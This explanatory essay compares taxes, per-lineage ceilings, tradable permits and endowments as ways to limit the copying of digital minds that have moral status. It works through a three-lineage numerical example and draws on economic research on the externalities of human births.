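# Taxes, quotas and tradable permits for copying digital minds

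## Why anyone would limit the copying of digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be an emulation, which is a working computer model of a particular human brain, or an AI that isn't based on any one person's brain. Either way, it is software and can be copied easily. This matters mainly if digital minds have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Each new copy would then have a claim to public money, hardware and perhaps a vote, and the minds that copy themselves most could end up with most of these. A government that wanted to prevent this could tax copies, cap their number, issue tradable permits for them, or stop allocating money and votes per mind.

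An instance is one running digital mind, counted separately from any others made from the same source. The original is the mind from which a set of copies descends, and a lineage is an original together with all its copies and their copies. These terms already fit today's AI systems. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build an economic model in which lineages of AI instances compete for computing resources, and they mention the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. Running many instances is now ordinary engineering, but there is no agreement that any of those instances is somebody.

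### How copying differs from having children

Laws and customs about reproduction developed around human babies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky list the facts behind them in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. A child mixes the genes of two parents, takes nine months to gestate and fifteen to twenty years to grow up, and inherits none of its parents' skills or knowledge. Parents have evolved feelings that make them look after it. None of this need hold for a digital mind. Making a copy takes as long as copying the software. The copy is identical to its source, so it starts as an adult and can begin copying itself at once. Given enough hardware, the population could double in minutes or hours.

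*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children a family for a century. At that rate, a population grows to about four and a half times its size in a generation. A lineage of digital minds that doubled every hour would grow that much in a little over two hours.

Hanson is mainly interested in how copying affects a labour market. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer (he calls her an "upload") who is indifferent to having more of herself around. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own hardware. The copy can start work immediately because it needs no upbringing or law school. If even a few lawyers reason this way, they keep copying until the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest that any one of them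 will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same lawyer.

How fast the number of digital minds can grow depends on how fast the hardware to run them can be built. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that manufacturers could keep building it quickly for as long as its output covers the cost. Population changes that would take humans several centuries might then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

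### How many digital minds to expect

No such population exists, and philosophers dispute whether an AI could ever belong to one. Most of the dispute is about sentience, the capacity to feel, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think this is the wrong test. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they define a person as anyone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and argue that an AI could have both without feeling anything. They do not believe that today's systems have these capacities, or that future ones will acquire them by accident.

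In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle. The median estimates of the chance that one would exist were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

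Caviola and Saad then asked how fast the population would grow, telling respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median answers were that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a thousand humans after one year, a million after two, a billion after five and a trillion after ten. A minority expected much slower growth, which raised the mean for the billion mark to 89 years, even excluding people who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably leans towards people who think digital minds are likely or important. The survey is therefore good evidence that informed people take explosive growth seriously, but it does not reliably show when digital minds would reach each level.

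Respondents named several things that might slow the growth: shortages of chips, energy and capital, weak demand, public opposition, and governments that ban digital minds or limit how fast they are produced. Some of these forecasts therefore already assume restrictions on copying. Some respondents, however, thought that if digital minds are allowed to copy themselves, runaway growth would probably outweigh any opposition to it.

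Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates the number of digital minds rather than their welfare. He calls them "largely hypothetical" for now, and avoids the dispute over consciousness by counting any AI system that shows enough of certain outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. He estimates a range for each possible use, from virtual friends to robot workers, and adds up the medians to get about 4.8 million in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. Adding up the tops of the ranges instead gives about 91 billion in 2050. He expects people's demand for such minds and comfort with them to limit the numbers more than the supply of computing power does.

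Shiller's model counts only minds that customers order. As he points out, it leaves out AI systems that act on their own account, which might reproduce if no regulation stopped them, possibly in very large numbers. That is the case in which people would want a limit on copying, so we can't use his totals to estimate how much copying there would be to restrain.

### The harms that a limit might target

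If digital minds come to exist and nobody limits their copying, several things could go wrong, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

Welfare funds could run out if digital minds copied themselves freely. Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that rich human societies let people have as many children as they like and also provide for children whose parents do not. They then imagine an upload who wants as large a clan of copies as possible. The copies are identical, so they want the same. Before long the clan cannot pay for its electricity or the rent on its processors, and the welfare system supports it. If the clan still grows faster than the economy, the money runs out, and either uploads die or they lose the ability to copy themselves.

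Shulman and Bostrom find the same problem in a universal basic income. If every mind receives an equal payment, the payment falls below what a human can live on as copies multiply. If payments go to whoever benefits most, they go to the minds that are cheapest to support, since the money that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. A state can also guarantee the rights of only so many digital minds, because they may be cheap to copy but expensive to protect from abuse, as *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* notes.

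If each copy of a digital mind could vote, elections could go to whoever copies fastest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws this conclusion about "one AI instance, one vote", which it describes as the most obvious rule. Changing the rule creates other problems. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) imagines a being that can divide and merge at will. If each part gets a full vote and a full stimulus cheque, the being can divide tactically to collect extra votes and cheques. If the parts must share one vote and one cheque, any part that would rather go on living separately either ends up poor and underrepresented or has to merge back into the others, which for that part might be much like dying.

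Someone other than the mind itself could also make the copies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds. A digital majority would also control welfare payments and property law, so losing elections could also mean losing control of public money.

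Copies compete with other users for processors and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom think unchecked copying could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine as natural resources grow scarce. Humans and older, less efficient digital minds might not survive on such wages. The size of this harm depends on the total number of instances, regardless of whose they are.

The last harm is that one lineage crowds out the rest, which could happen even in a population of modest size. Hanson pictures billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads filling almost every kind of job, and he expects the values of those few to become dominant. Lo and Zhao stress that instances of one lineage also share infrastructure and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), so a single fault can affect them all at once. Such a fault would presumably halt an economy staffed by one lineage.

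Freezing the total number of instances would ease the pressure on hardware, but a dominant lineage would remain dominant. Giving each lineage one vote, whatever its size, would prevent lineages from winning elections by making more copies, though those copies would still need hardware.

### The garden-debris reactor

Limits on reproduction sound ugly, and a digital mind with moral status might object to them as strongly as a person would. Shulman and Bostrom think human societies would also restrict reproduction if people could put garden debris into a biochemical reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Otherwise, some people would make enormous numbers of children they couldn't support, which would quickly bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover a child's needs before making it, or the state might allocate reproductive permits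 by quota. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, they argue, constitutions would probably change too, to stop whoever could afford the most voting clones from winning elections. For instance, people who duplicated themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates.

If limits on copying would be acceptable for humans who could copy themselves, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds, who can. The restriction would then depend on what a being can do rather than what it is made of, which matters for any test of non-discrimination.

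The reactor example works rather well as an argument against treating reproductive freedom as sacred, because it shows how far that freedom depends on babies being slow to make. It is a weaker guide to policy, since what societies would do under pressure is not always what they ought to do. The reactor also produces helpless babies, whereas Hanson's lawyer produces another lawyer. A bond to cover the newcomer's needs has an obvious purpose for a baby, but a less obvious one for an adult with a job offer.

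### Externalities and the four instruments

Unrestricted copying creates what economists call an externality, which is a cost or benefit to others that the actor does not pay for or receive. A mind that makes a copy will consider the price of the hardware and the wages the copy can earn. It has no such reason to consider that everyone else's basic income will shrink and their votes will count for less.

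A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm an action does to others, so that whoever takes the action accounts for that harm. Suppose a copy is worth 40 credits a year to its maker and costs everyone else 50. Without a tax, the maker creates it and the world is 10 credits a year worse off. With a tax of 50 credits a year, the maker doesn't create it. A copy worth 70 credits a year would still be made under the same tax, and should be, because its benefit exceeds the harm by 20.

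Some losses to neighbours do not call for such a tax. A lineage that bids up the price of processors hurts other buyers, but the sellers gain what the buyers lose, so economists do not ordinarily treat a price change alone as waste. The hardware harm is therefore harder to fit into this scheme than the welfare harm.

There are four main instruments:

- A copy tax is a charge for creating an instance or for each period in which it runs.
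- A per-lineage ceiling is a fixed maximum number of instances that may descend from one original.
- A copying permit is a transferable right to run one instance, out of a total that the authorities fix.
- A lineage endowment is a fixed public grant to a lineage, which its members divide among themselves however many they are.

Like the endowment, bonds and shared votes are meant to stop extra copies from bringing extra claims on the public.

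Few writers have proposed such measures for digital minds, and most of them only in passing. Hanson remarks that politicians who feel forced to act would do better to tax copies than to forbid them. No government has tried any of these measures on digital minds, and in 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of none that had a plan for the arrival of such minds. The evidence therefore has to come largely from economic theory, proposals to license human births, and limits that governments have placed on human families.

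### Three lineages

Taxes, quotas and tradable permits are easier to compare with an example population of three lineages, A, B and C. The numbers are invented and are not forecasts.

After running costs, the nth copy is worth 120 − n credits a year to lineage A. Its first copy brings in 119 credits, its sixtieth 60, and its 120th nothing. The nth copy is worth 60 − n to B and 30 − n to C. The values fall because each new copy competes with the earlier ones for the same work, much as Hanson's lawyer drives down her own wage. With no restriction, each lineage keeps copying until the next copy would make a loss, which for A is the 121st.

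| Lineage | Yearly value of the nth copy, in credits | Instances without restriction | Share of all instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 − n | 120 | 57% |
| B | 60 − n | 60 | 29% |
| C | 30 − n | 30 | 14% |

There are 210 instances in total, not counting the three originals. If every instance has a vote and A's members vote together, they outvote B and C combined by 120 to 90. A public fund that pays each instance the same amount gives 57% of its money to A.

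The example treats each lineage as a single decision-maker, which real lineages might not be. Hanson expects some copy families to decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their prices up, and others to use looser arrangements. The formulas also include only a copy's value to its own lineage. Whether 210 is too many depends on how much each copy harms everyone else.

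## Taxing each new copy

A copy tax lets each lineage decide how many copies to make, provided it pays for the harm they do. Suppose each copy in the three-lineage example does 20 credits' worth of harm to everyone else a year, and the authorities charge that amount for each running copy. A lineage then stops copying when its next copy would be worth less than 20 credits a year to it. A stops at 100 copies, B at 40 and C at 10, so the total falls from 210 to 150.

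The 60 copies that the lineages give up were worth 570 credits a year to them and did 1,200 credits of harm, so the population as a whole gains 630. The authorities can achieve this without knowing what any copy is worth, because each lineage knows the value of its own copies. A complete ban would do much worse, because it would prevent 4,200 credits of harm but eliminate 210 copies worth 9,345.

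The tax also raises money. At 20 credits each, the 150 remaining copies bring in 3,000 credits a year, which equals the harm they still do. In principle, the authorities could use this money to compensate everyone the copies hurt.

Hanson, who prefers a tax on copies to a ban, would use the money in this way. His first choice, though, is for politicians to do nothing. He expects uploads to raise total wealth even while wages fall, so people who own a spread of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, could stop working and still get richer. But if voters force politicians to act, he thinks the proceeds of the tax should go to those who would otherwise lose. Wealth would then grow more slowly than it would without the tax, but faster than it would without uploads. He is less sure that governments can manage the compensation. Someone has to identify the losers, and political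 systems have often failed to find deals that leave everyone better off. (He also admits in a note that, counted per copy, the tax would fall on the poor.)

Hanson proposes taxing uploads as well as copies, so someone who uploaded but never made a copy would also pay. The harm from copying doesn't justify taxing that person. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads, like treating uploads as property, might be unwise because they could endanger peace. He argues that groups that live, work and trade together rarely fight, while segregated groups fight more often. He gives no figure for "heavy", but the Pigouvian rule supplies a limit because it doesn't justify charging a copy more than the harm it does.

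### Taxing some kinds of mind and subsidising others

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) proposes a tax based on the kind of mind rather than the number of copies. He imagines uploads who hire specialised software modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally to make decisions about their own lives, because anyone who does these things unaided falls behind. The result could be a rich economy with nobody conscious in it, or the winners might stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. He calls the minds that would lose out "eudaemonic". They are conscious and do some things for their own sake, such as joking, dancing and philosophy.

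This outsourcing would often be the most efficient way to get a task done, so banning it would be expensive. Bostrom would instead tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the greatest returns, just as lineage A keeps its hundred most valuable copies under the flat tax.

He also explains why people who value such minds might not pay for them. A million people may all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. Richer and less eudaemonic minds might also seize property or capture governments, and the eudaemonic minds' own values might drift.

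Bostrom would set the rate in this scheme at whatever level keeps eudaemonic minds thriving, not by estimating harm, so officials would have to adjust it until they saw the outcome they wanted. They would also have to decide which minds are eudaemonic, which a tax on copies doesn't require. He thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could keep such a policy going, because rivals that taxed nothing would outgrow any smaller power that tried it.

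His tax would do little to limit the number of copies. If each mind received the subsidy separately, a million identical copies of one contented philosopher would collect it a million times.

### How large the tax should be

Officials need to know how much harm one more copy does to set a Pigouvian tax on copies. Nobody has such figures for digital minds, but economists have studied the equivalent problem for human births, mostly in connection with pollution.

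In *The Ultimate Externality* (1998), the economist Jon Harford considered parents who care about their children's welfare and who consume a good that pollutes. He concluded that an efficient outcome requires a tax on having children as well as a tax on pollution, even though each child would grow up to pay the tax on its own pollution. As Hirazawa, Kamada and Sato (2006) summarise his reasoning in *Altruism, Environmental Externality and Fertility*, parents ignore the fact that an extra child adds to total consumption of the polluting good. Capital needs no tax in Harford's model, because leaving wealth to one's children harms nobody else.

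The pollution tax isn't enough because each new person also takes a share of the revenue from everyone else, an effect that Bohn and Stuart (2015) examine in *Calculation of a Population Externality*. Suppose a pollution tax raises 1,000 credits and the government shares them equally among 100 people, who get 10 each. If one more person arrives, each share falls to about 9.90, and the others together lose the 9.90 credits that the newcomer receives. The newcomer's parents have no reason to count that loss, however carefully the government taxes pollution.

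A state that taxed processors and electricity and divided the proceeds equally among all minds would have the same problem with copies. Each copy would still take a share of the common fund, even though electricity would be priced correctly.

The problem comes from sharing per head, and other arrangements can avoid it. Harford (2000), in *Methods of pricing common property use and some implications for optimal child-bearing*, modelled people who catch fish from a common stock. In this model, taxing both the catch and childbearing gives an efficient result, but so do transferable fishing quotas that people own as assets, with no tax on children. Bohn and Stuart reach a similar conclusion about pollution permits if families hold permanent private rights to the revenue. Parents with more children would then divide their own holding among more heirs, and other families would lose nothing. Bohn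 and Stuart doubt that this can work in practice, because a later government could take the rights away.

Bohn and Stuart also put numbers on the tax. They assume that greenhouse gas emissions above some level would be catastrophic, so the government caps them, and every additional person means that more people have to share the same total. The right tax on a birth is then the present value of the harm done by the child and by all of the child's descendants. In outline, their formula is

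tax = N₁D₁H₁ + N₂D₂H₂ + N₃D₃H₃ + …

where N is the number of descendants in each future generation (starting with the child), D is the discount factor that converts that generation's harm into today's money, and H is the harm that each descendant does. In the simplest version of their model, once the population has stopped growing, this reduces to H × b/(1 − b), where b is the weight that a parent gives to a child's welfare. If b equals 1/(1 + r), where r is an interest rate per generation, the tax is simply H/r.

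A model using figures based on world growth and American family spending gives a tax of 11% of a parent's income per child when the cap begins, rising to 21.1% in the long run. For an American adult, that comes to about $10,000 a year for 30 years, which would raise the yearly cost of a child from about $13,000 to about $23,000. World population peaks at 1.28 times its starting level with the tax and 3.76 times without it. Without the tax, income per adult, adjusted for productivity growth, settles at a little over half its level with the tax.

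These numbers are large, but they depend heavily on assumptions. The long-run tax falls to 5.1% of income if the population would not have grown without the tax. It rises to 95.7% under different assumptions about what parents want, and it eventually falls to zero if clean technology is good enough. Gerlagh and Galeotti (2022) put the whole climate cost of a child at about 22,000 euros in 2020. Bohn and Stuart's $10,000 a year for 30 years is worth roughly $154,000 at the start if discounted at 5%. Bohn and Stuart also cite an earlier estimate by Kelly and Kolstad of only $200 to $800. The estimates vary this widely even though they all concern the same greenhouse gases, and officials pricing a copy of a digital mind would have much less evidence to use.

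Gerlagh and Galeotti agree that one instrument is not enough. In their model, world population peaks at 14.6 billion if governments use carbon prices alone, and at 11.6 billion if they combine them with family planning.

It can even be unclear whether adding a person harms or benefits others overall. In *An Externality Exercise*, the economist David Friedman describes trying to add up the harms and benefits of one more child to other people. He could not tell whether the total was positive or negative, and so whether governments should tax or subsidise births. Bohn and Stuart calculate only the effect of emissions, but they mention two benefits of a larger population. More people may produce more useful knowledge, and a new worker's social security taxes support other people's parents. Copies could provide both kinds of benefit from their first day.

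Knowing whether there are too many minds or too few also isn't enough to determine the right tax. Hirazawa and colleagues describe an economy with too few children in which the best policy still includes a tax on births. Parents there save too much for each child because they ignore the pollution from the extra capital, and this makes children so expensive that parents have fewer than would be best. Once the government taxes inheritance, births rise above the best level unless it taxes them too. If society gives future people more weight than parents do, however, the best policy may be a child allowance. By analogy, a shortage of copies caused by, say, a monopoly in processors would not show that copies do no harm.

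### The charge for a copy and its descendants

For digital minds, the sum over descendants takes only a few lines. Suppose that a copy harms others by h credits a year, that the interest rate is r, and that the group made up of the copy and its descendants grows by a fraction g each year. The group does h credits of harm in the first year, h(1 + g) in the second and h(1 + g)² in the third. If we count each year's harm at the end of the year, the first year's has a present value of h/(1 + r), and each later year's is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before. As long as g is smaller than r, these amounts shrink, and they add up to

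h / (r − g).

With h = 20, r = 10% and g = 5%, the charge is 400 credits. The charge would be 200 if the copy never copied itself, so half of the 400 is for its descendants. If g is 9% instead, the charge rises to 2,000.

A state that collects 400 for the first copy must not also charge its descendants, because that would charge for the same harm twice. It could instead charge every copy 200 on the day it is created. The present value of all those payments is also 400.

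Once g reaches r, the yearly amounts no longer shrink and the sum is infinite. This could easily happen with digital minds, because a lineage that can double in hours will outgrow any familiar interest rate. Hanson expects interest rates to rise as uploads run faster and accumulate wealth faster, but rates might not keep up with copying.

An infinite charge means that g can't stay that high forever, not that the first copy does infinite harm. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, far slower than exponential growth. The true sum is therefore finite, but it depends heavily on when the growth stops. If a group doubles every year for five years and then stays constant, the charge for its first copy is about 4,400 credits. If it doubles for six years, the charge is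 about 8,000. No official could defend either figure against a legal challenge from a lineage. It is much safer to charge each copy for its own harm and leave its descendants to pay for theirs.

### Charging by the year or at creation

At an interest rate of 10%, a yearly charge of 20 credits on a copy that runs forever has the same present value as a single charge of 200 at creation, so a maker who expected to pay either one would make the same copies. The yearly charge suits copies that run only briefly, and officials can revise it if they find they set it too high or too low.

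A yearly charge is enough if it covers all the harm, whoever makes the copy expects to bear the cost, and the authorities can collect it for as long as the harm lasts. A tax on electricity alone fails the first condition because it doesn't cover any harm from the copy's vote or its share of the common fund. The second condition fails if a firm makes a thousand minds, sells their first year of work and then dissolves, because the firm will not care what the minds owe in the second year.

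Collecting the tax is the hardest condition to meet. Hanson imagines copies who run out of money and have to be "evicted" from their brains and bodies. If digital minds have moral status, a decent state could hardly evict them to collect a tax. A bankrupt copy would then keep running and drawing on the common fund without paying, so the state would need to charge the maker at creation, when the maker wants the copy and has the money to pay for it.

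With a yearly charge, a lineage saves money whenever it shuts an instance down. A creation charge is paid only once, when the copy is made, so it discourages new copies without making existing ones more expensive to keep. That seems a strong reason to prefer the creation charge wherever a lineage can delete its own members.

Research on human families gives more support to yearly charges. In *Endogenous Education Duration, Fertility Choice, and Mortality*, Palokangas (2026) argues that a tax on births might be enough if crowding were the only problem. But in his model families also choose how long their children study, and longer schooling lowers mortality. He therefore recommends student grants, public health care and a poll tax on workers that would partly reflect the cost of crowding. Copies need no schooling, so his argument against relying on a birth tax is weaker for them. It would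 be strong again if makers could choose how much to spend on training a copy for a new trade and that training benefited others.

A government can also tax the number of minds without treating existing minds harshly. Cigno and Pettini (1999), in *Taxing Family Size and Subsidising Child-Specific Commodities?*, found that it may be best to tax family size while subsidising the goods children need, provided the government can tell those goods from the ones adults use. For digital minds, this might mean taxing each new copy while subsidising backup storage for every mind.

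### The flat tax and the largest lineage

The flat tax of 20 credits makes one problem worse, which is A's dominance over the other lineages. A's share of all instances rises from 57% to 67%, and it can now outvote B and C combined by 100 to 50 instead of 120 to 90. This happens because each lineage gives up 20 copies, which is a sixth of A's copies, a third of B's and two-thirds of C's. A heavier flat tax increases the imbalance further. At 60 credits, A has 60 copies and B and C make none.

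This result depends on the shape of demand. In the example, each additional copy is worth one credit less than the one before, so the tax removes the same number of copies from every lineage. Suppose instead that a copy costs 20 credits a year to run, and that the number of copies a lineage wants is inversely proportional to their cost including tax. Every lineage then has a constant elasticity of demand of one, meaning that a small percentage rise in cost reduces the number of copies by the same percentage. Without a tax, the lineages could again have 120, 60 and 30 copies. A tax of 20 credits doubles the cost and halves the number of copies in each lineage, to 60, 30 and 15, so A's share stays at 57%. If A's elasticity were two and the others' were still one, A would fall to 30 copies and its share to 40%.

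Nobody knows which of these cases best describes digital minds. In the labour market that Hanson describes, the lineage that accepts the lowest wage takes most of the jobs in its trade. A flat tax adds the same amount to every competitor's costs, so the cheapest lineage stays the cheapest and will keep displacing its rivals, though it may make fewer copies.

A tax that rises with the size of the lineage deals with this more directly. Suppose the first 30 copies are free and each later copy costs 1 credit a year more than the one before, so the 31st costs 1 credit and the 75th costs 45. A stops at 75 copies because its 75th is worth 45 credits a year. B stops at 45, and C keeps all 30 of its copies and pays nothing.

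| | No tax | Flat tax of 20 | Rising tax of n − 30 above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's copies (share) | 120 (57%) | 100 (67%) | 75 (50%) |
| B's copies (share) | 60 (29%) | 40 (27%) | 45 (30%) |
| C's copies (share) | 30 (14%) | 10 (7%) | 30 (20%) |
| Total copies | 210 | 150 | 150 |
| Yearly revenue, in credits | 0 | 3,000 | 1,155 |
| Yearly value of the copies given up, in credits | 0 | 570 | 1,095 |

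The two taxes give the same total number of copies, but under the rising tax A no longer has a majority. The population is also less productive, because A forgoes a 76th copy that would have been worth 44 credits while C runs a 30th copy worth nothing. The copies given up are worth almost twice as much as under the flat tax, and the revenue is much lower. A lineage that could register as four lineages of 30 copies each would also avoid the rising tax entirely.

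These losses are worth accepting only if a large lineage does harm that several small ones would not, such as outvoting everyone else or failing all at once. If the nth copy in a lineage does n − 30 credits of such harm, the rising tax is itself a Pigouvian tax.

If copies do both kinds of harm, the Pigouvian rule would add the two charges together. A would then have 65 copies, B 35 and C 10. A's share of the 110 copies would be 59%, slightly higher than with no tax, because the flat charge reduces the smaller lineages by a larger proportion. Pricing each harm correctly would therefore not prevent a majority. A government that wanted above all to prevent one would have to exempt small lineages from the flat charge, or raise the rising charge above the level that matches the harm.

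### Taxes on tokens and computation

Some proposals to tax today's AI look similar to a copy tax. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with Axios. (A token is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes.) Perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earned each time someone used its model would go to the government, which would redistribute it. Amodei was worried about people losing office jobs to AI, and the tax is meant to share the gains with them. The case for it doesn't depend on the AI having interests of its own or on there being too many instances of it.

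A tax meant to raise revenue works best if AI use keeps growing, because growth brings in more revenue. But a copy tax is meant to discourage some copying, so a fall in revenue could be a sign that it is working.

A tax on usage or sales would also fall on different minds than a tax on copies. Under a tax on tokens or processor time, one instance running at double speed pays as much as two ordinary instances, although it might have only one vote and one basic income. An idle copy with a vote pays almost nothing. A tax on sales, like Amodei's, would miss a mind that copied itself and worked for itself without selling anything. Software that nobody believes to be conscious would be taxed in full, even though it has no claim on public funds.

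A tax on computation is the closest alternative to a copy tax when the concern is demand for electricity and processors. A fast instance uses more of both than a slow one, but a copy tax would charge the same for each.

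## A fixed ceiling on copies per original

Under the flat tax, lineage A ended up with two-thirds of all instances and could keep them as long as it paid the tax. If the law instead allows only 50 copies per original, A can have at most 50, no matter how much it earns or offers to pay for more.

The best argument for a ceiling is that, of the four instruments, it alone directly limits the size of each lineage. Under a tax, a lineage can grow as large as it will pay for. An endowment only removes the reward for growth, and permits fix the total number of copies but not who holds the permits. A ceiling also gives every original the same allowance, much as a democracy gives each citizen one vote and lets nobody buy a second. Anyone who thinks the danger in copying is domination has reason to prefer a ceiling to a tax, because the lineages best placed to dominate can probably also best afford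 the tax.

A fixed ceiling also spares officials from putting a price on the harm each copy does, which economists have found very hard to do for human births. Officials still have to choose a number, and they may choose a bad one. But if the limit is 50, for example, a court that counts 51 copies in a lineage can find a violation without estimating the harm.

The ceiling limits a lineage's size but not its share of all copies, and elections depend on that share. If B and C wanted only ten copies each, A's 50 would still be 71% of all copies.

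### What the ceiling counts

A legislature could limit how many instances a lineage runs at one time, how many copies it ever makes, or how many it makes in a year. Deleting or pausing a member makes room for another only under the first kind of limit.

If the ceiling applies to running instances, deleting one immediately frees a place. Shulman and Bostrom note that a copy of the newest edition can replace a deleted digital mind at once, and they expect economic pressure to push owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often, to get more value from the same hardware. A ceiling on running instances would add to this pressure even where hardware is plentiful. For example, if A is at its limit and one of its members earns 75 credits a year while a newer edition would earn 100, A gains 25 credits a year by deleting the older one, whereas it would run both if there were no ceiling. The ceiling may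 therefore reward lineages for harming their members, since Shulman and Bostrom think that dying young may be a serious deprivation for a mind that could have lived a long time.

Pausing causes a different problem. A could keep 100 copies, running 50 one day and the other 50 the next. It would use only as much processing as 50 copies, but if paused minds keep their votes and their claims on public funds, A would have doubled both. The law could prevent this by counting paused minds too, but then only deletion would free a place.

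A ceiling on the number of copies ever made creates no incentive to delete or pause anyone. Many countries limit sperm donors in this way. However, the lineage can never replace its losses. If accidents destroyed 2% of its members each year, a lineage of 50 would shrink to 25 in about 34 years. This ceiling also works badly for short-lived copies, because a copy that runs for one afternoon to finish a report uses up as much of the allowance as one that runs for a century.

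A ceiling on the rate of copying only delays growth. If each lineage may make five copies a year, all three have 30 after six years. A and B both have 60 after twelve, and A reaches its full 120 after twenty-four. The delay might be long enough for a government to build more hardware or rewrite its election law. Under this rule, a lineage can replace a deleted member only by using part of a later year's allowance, and it gains no extra copies by pausing a member. The allowance has to belong to the lineage as a whole, because if every member may make one copy a year, the lineage doubles annually and grows from one member to 128 in seven years.

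An original and its copies also have to share the allowance. If fifty copies disagreed, each would have a reason to copy itself early, before the others used up the places. The original could prevent this by dividing the allowance in advance, but later copies would then be bound by a division they never agreed to.

### What a ceiling of 50 costs

Suppose the authorities allow each lineage in the example to run 50 copies. A and B stop at 50, while C still makes 30, which is all it wanted. A's share falls from 57% to 38%, and B and C together can now outvote A by 80 to 50.

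The 130 remaining copies are worth 6,885 credits a year to their lineages. If the authorities kept the total at 130 but put each copy where it was worth most, the copies would be worth 8,318. The 1,433-credit gap exists because the ceiling stops A from making a 51st copy worth 69 credits, while B runs a 50th worth 10 and C a 30th worth nothing. Moving one place from C to A would add 69 credits, and further moves would add value until the last copy in each lineage was worth about the same. A flat tax of 26 or 27 credits would produce almost exactly that arrangement.

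| | No limit | Ceiling of 50 | 130 copies placed where worth most | Ceiling of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's copies (share) | 120 (57%) | 50 (38%) | 94 (72%) | 89 (just under 50%) |
| B's copies (share) | 60 (29%) | 50 (38%) | 33 (25%) | 60 (34%) |
| C's copies (share) | 30 (14%) | 30 (23%) | 3 (2%) | 30 (17%) |
| Total copies | 210 | 130 | 130 | 179 |
| Yearly value to the lineages, in credits | 9,345 | 6,885 | 8,318 | 8,880 |
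| Yearly value less 20 credits of harm per copy | 5,145 | 4,285 | 5,718 | 5,300 |

Defenders of the ceiling can accept this loss because the more valuable arrangement gives A 72% of the copies, enough to outvote B and C on everything. The credits don't measure what B and C lose as a result. A's willingness to pay a lot for that power won't persuade someone who wants a ceiling in order to stop A from ruling the others.

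This defence only works if large lineages do some special harm. If each copy does 20 credits of harm regardless of whose it is, the ceiling of 50 is worse than no limit. It prevents 1,600 credits of harm by eliminating 80 copies worth 2,460, a net loss of 860 credits a year. If size also does the harm that justified the rising tax, n − 30 credits for the nth copy after the 30th, the ceiling prevents another 4,140 credits of harm and leaves the population 3,280 better off. Two taxes that matched the two harms would produce a larger gain of 3,940, but A would keep its majority.

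A ceiling of 50 is also much tighter than it needs to be to prevent a majority. With a ceiling of 89, A falls just short of half, and B and C keep every copy they want. The 31 copies that A gives up were worth only 465 credits a year and would have done 620 credits of harm at the flat rate, so this ceiling brings a net gain even before counting the benefit of fairer elections. But 89 is the right number only because B and C happen to want 90 copies between them. If C left, A would outvote B by 89 to 60. A government that wanted the highest ceiling that prevents a majority would therefore have to revise it whenever any lineage grew or shrank, and A would have an interest in discouraging the others from growing.

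### New originals

A ceiling per original does not limit the total number of copies if people can make new originals. Every human who uploads is a new original, and so is every AI that a company trains from scratch. With a ceiling of 50 copies each, eight billion uploaded people could make 400 billion copies within the rules.

The ceiling even gives firms a reason to make new originals. A's 51st to 100th copies would be worth 2,225 credits a year if the law allowed them. A second original that could do the same work could supply 50 copies to take those jobs, and at an interest rate of 10% a firm would find it worth spending about 22,000 credits to create one. (Registering part of an existing lineage as a new one would be cheaper still, if the authorities failed to notice.)

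How bad it is to have more unrelated originals depends on the harm in question. More of them might help if the worry is that one lineage will outvote everyone or fail all at once. They would not relieve a shortage of processors or stop a basic income from shrinking with every new claimant.

The authorities could instead fix the total and divide it equally among originals. A total of 150 gives three originals 50 copies each. When a fourth original arrives, the allowance drops to 37, and a lineage that already has 50 copies has 13 too many. Somebody would have to pause or delete the extra copies, or the newcomer would have to wait for places to come free. Limiting the number of originals avoids this but leaves some minds or would-be uploaders with no allowance, which undermines the claim that a ceiling treats everyone alike.

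### A ceiling for stallions

In May 2020 the Jockey Club, which keeps the registry of Thoroughbred horses in North America, adopted a rule that stallions born in 2020 or later could mate with at most 140 mares a year. The club was worried about inbreeding because a growing share of mares went to a small group of popular stallions, even as fewer Thoroughbreds were being born. Like a ceiling on lineages, the limit was meant to reduce concentration, not the total number of horses.

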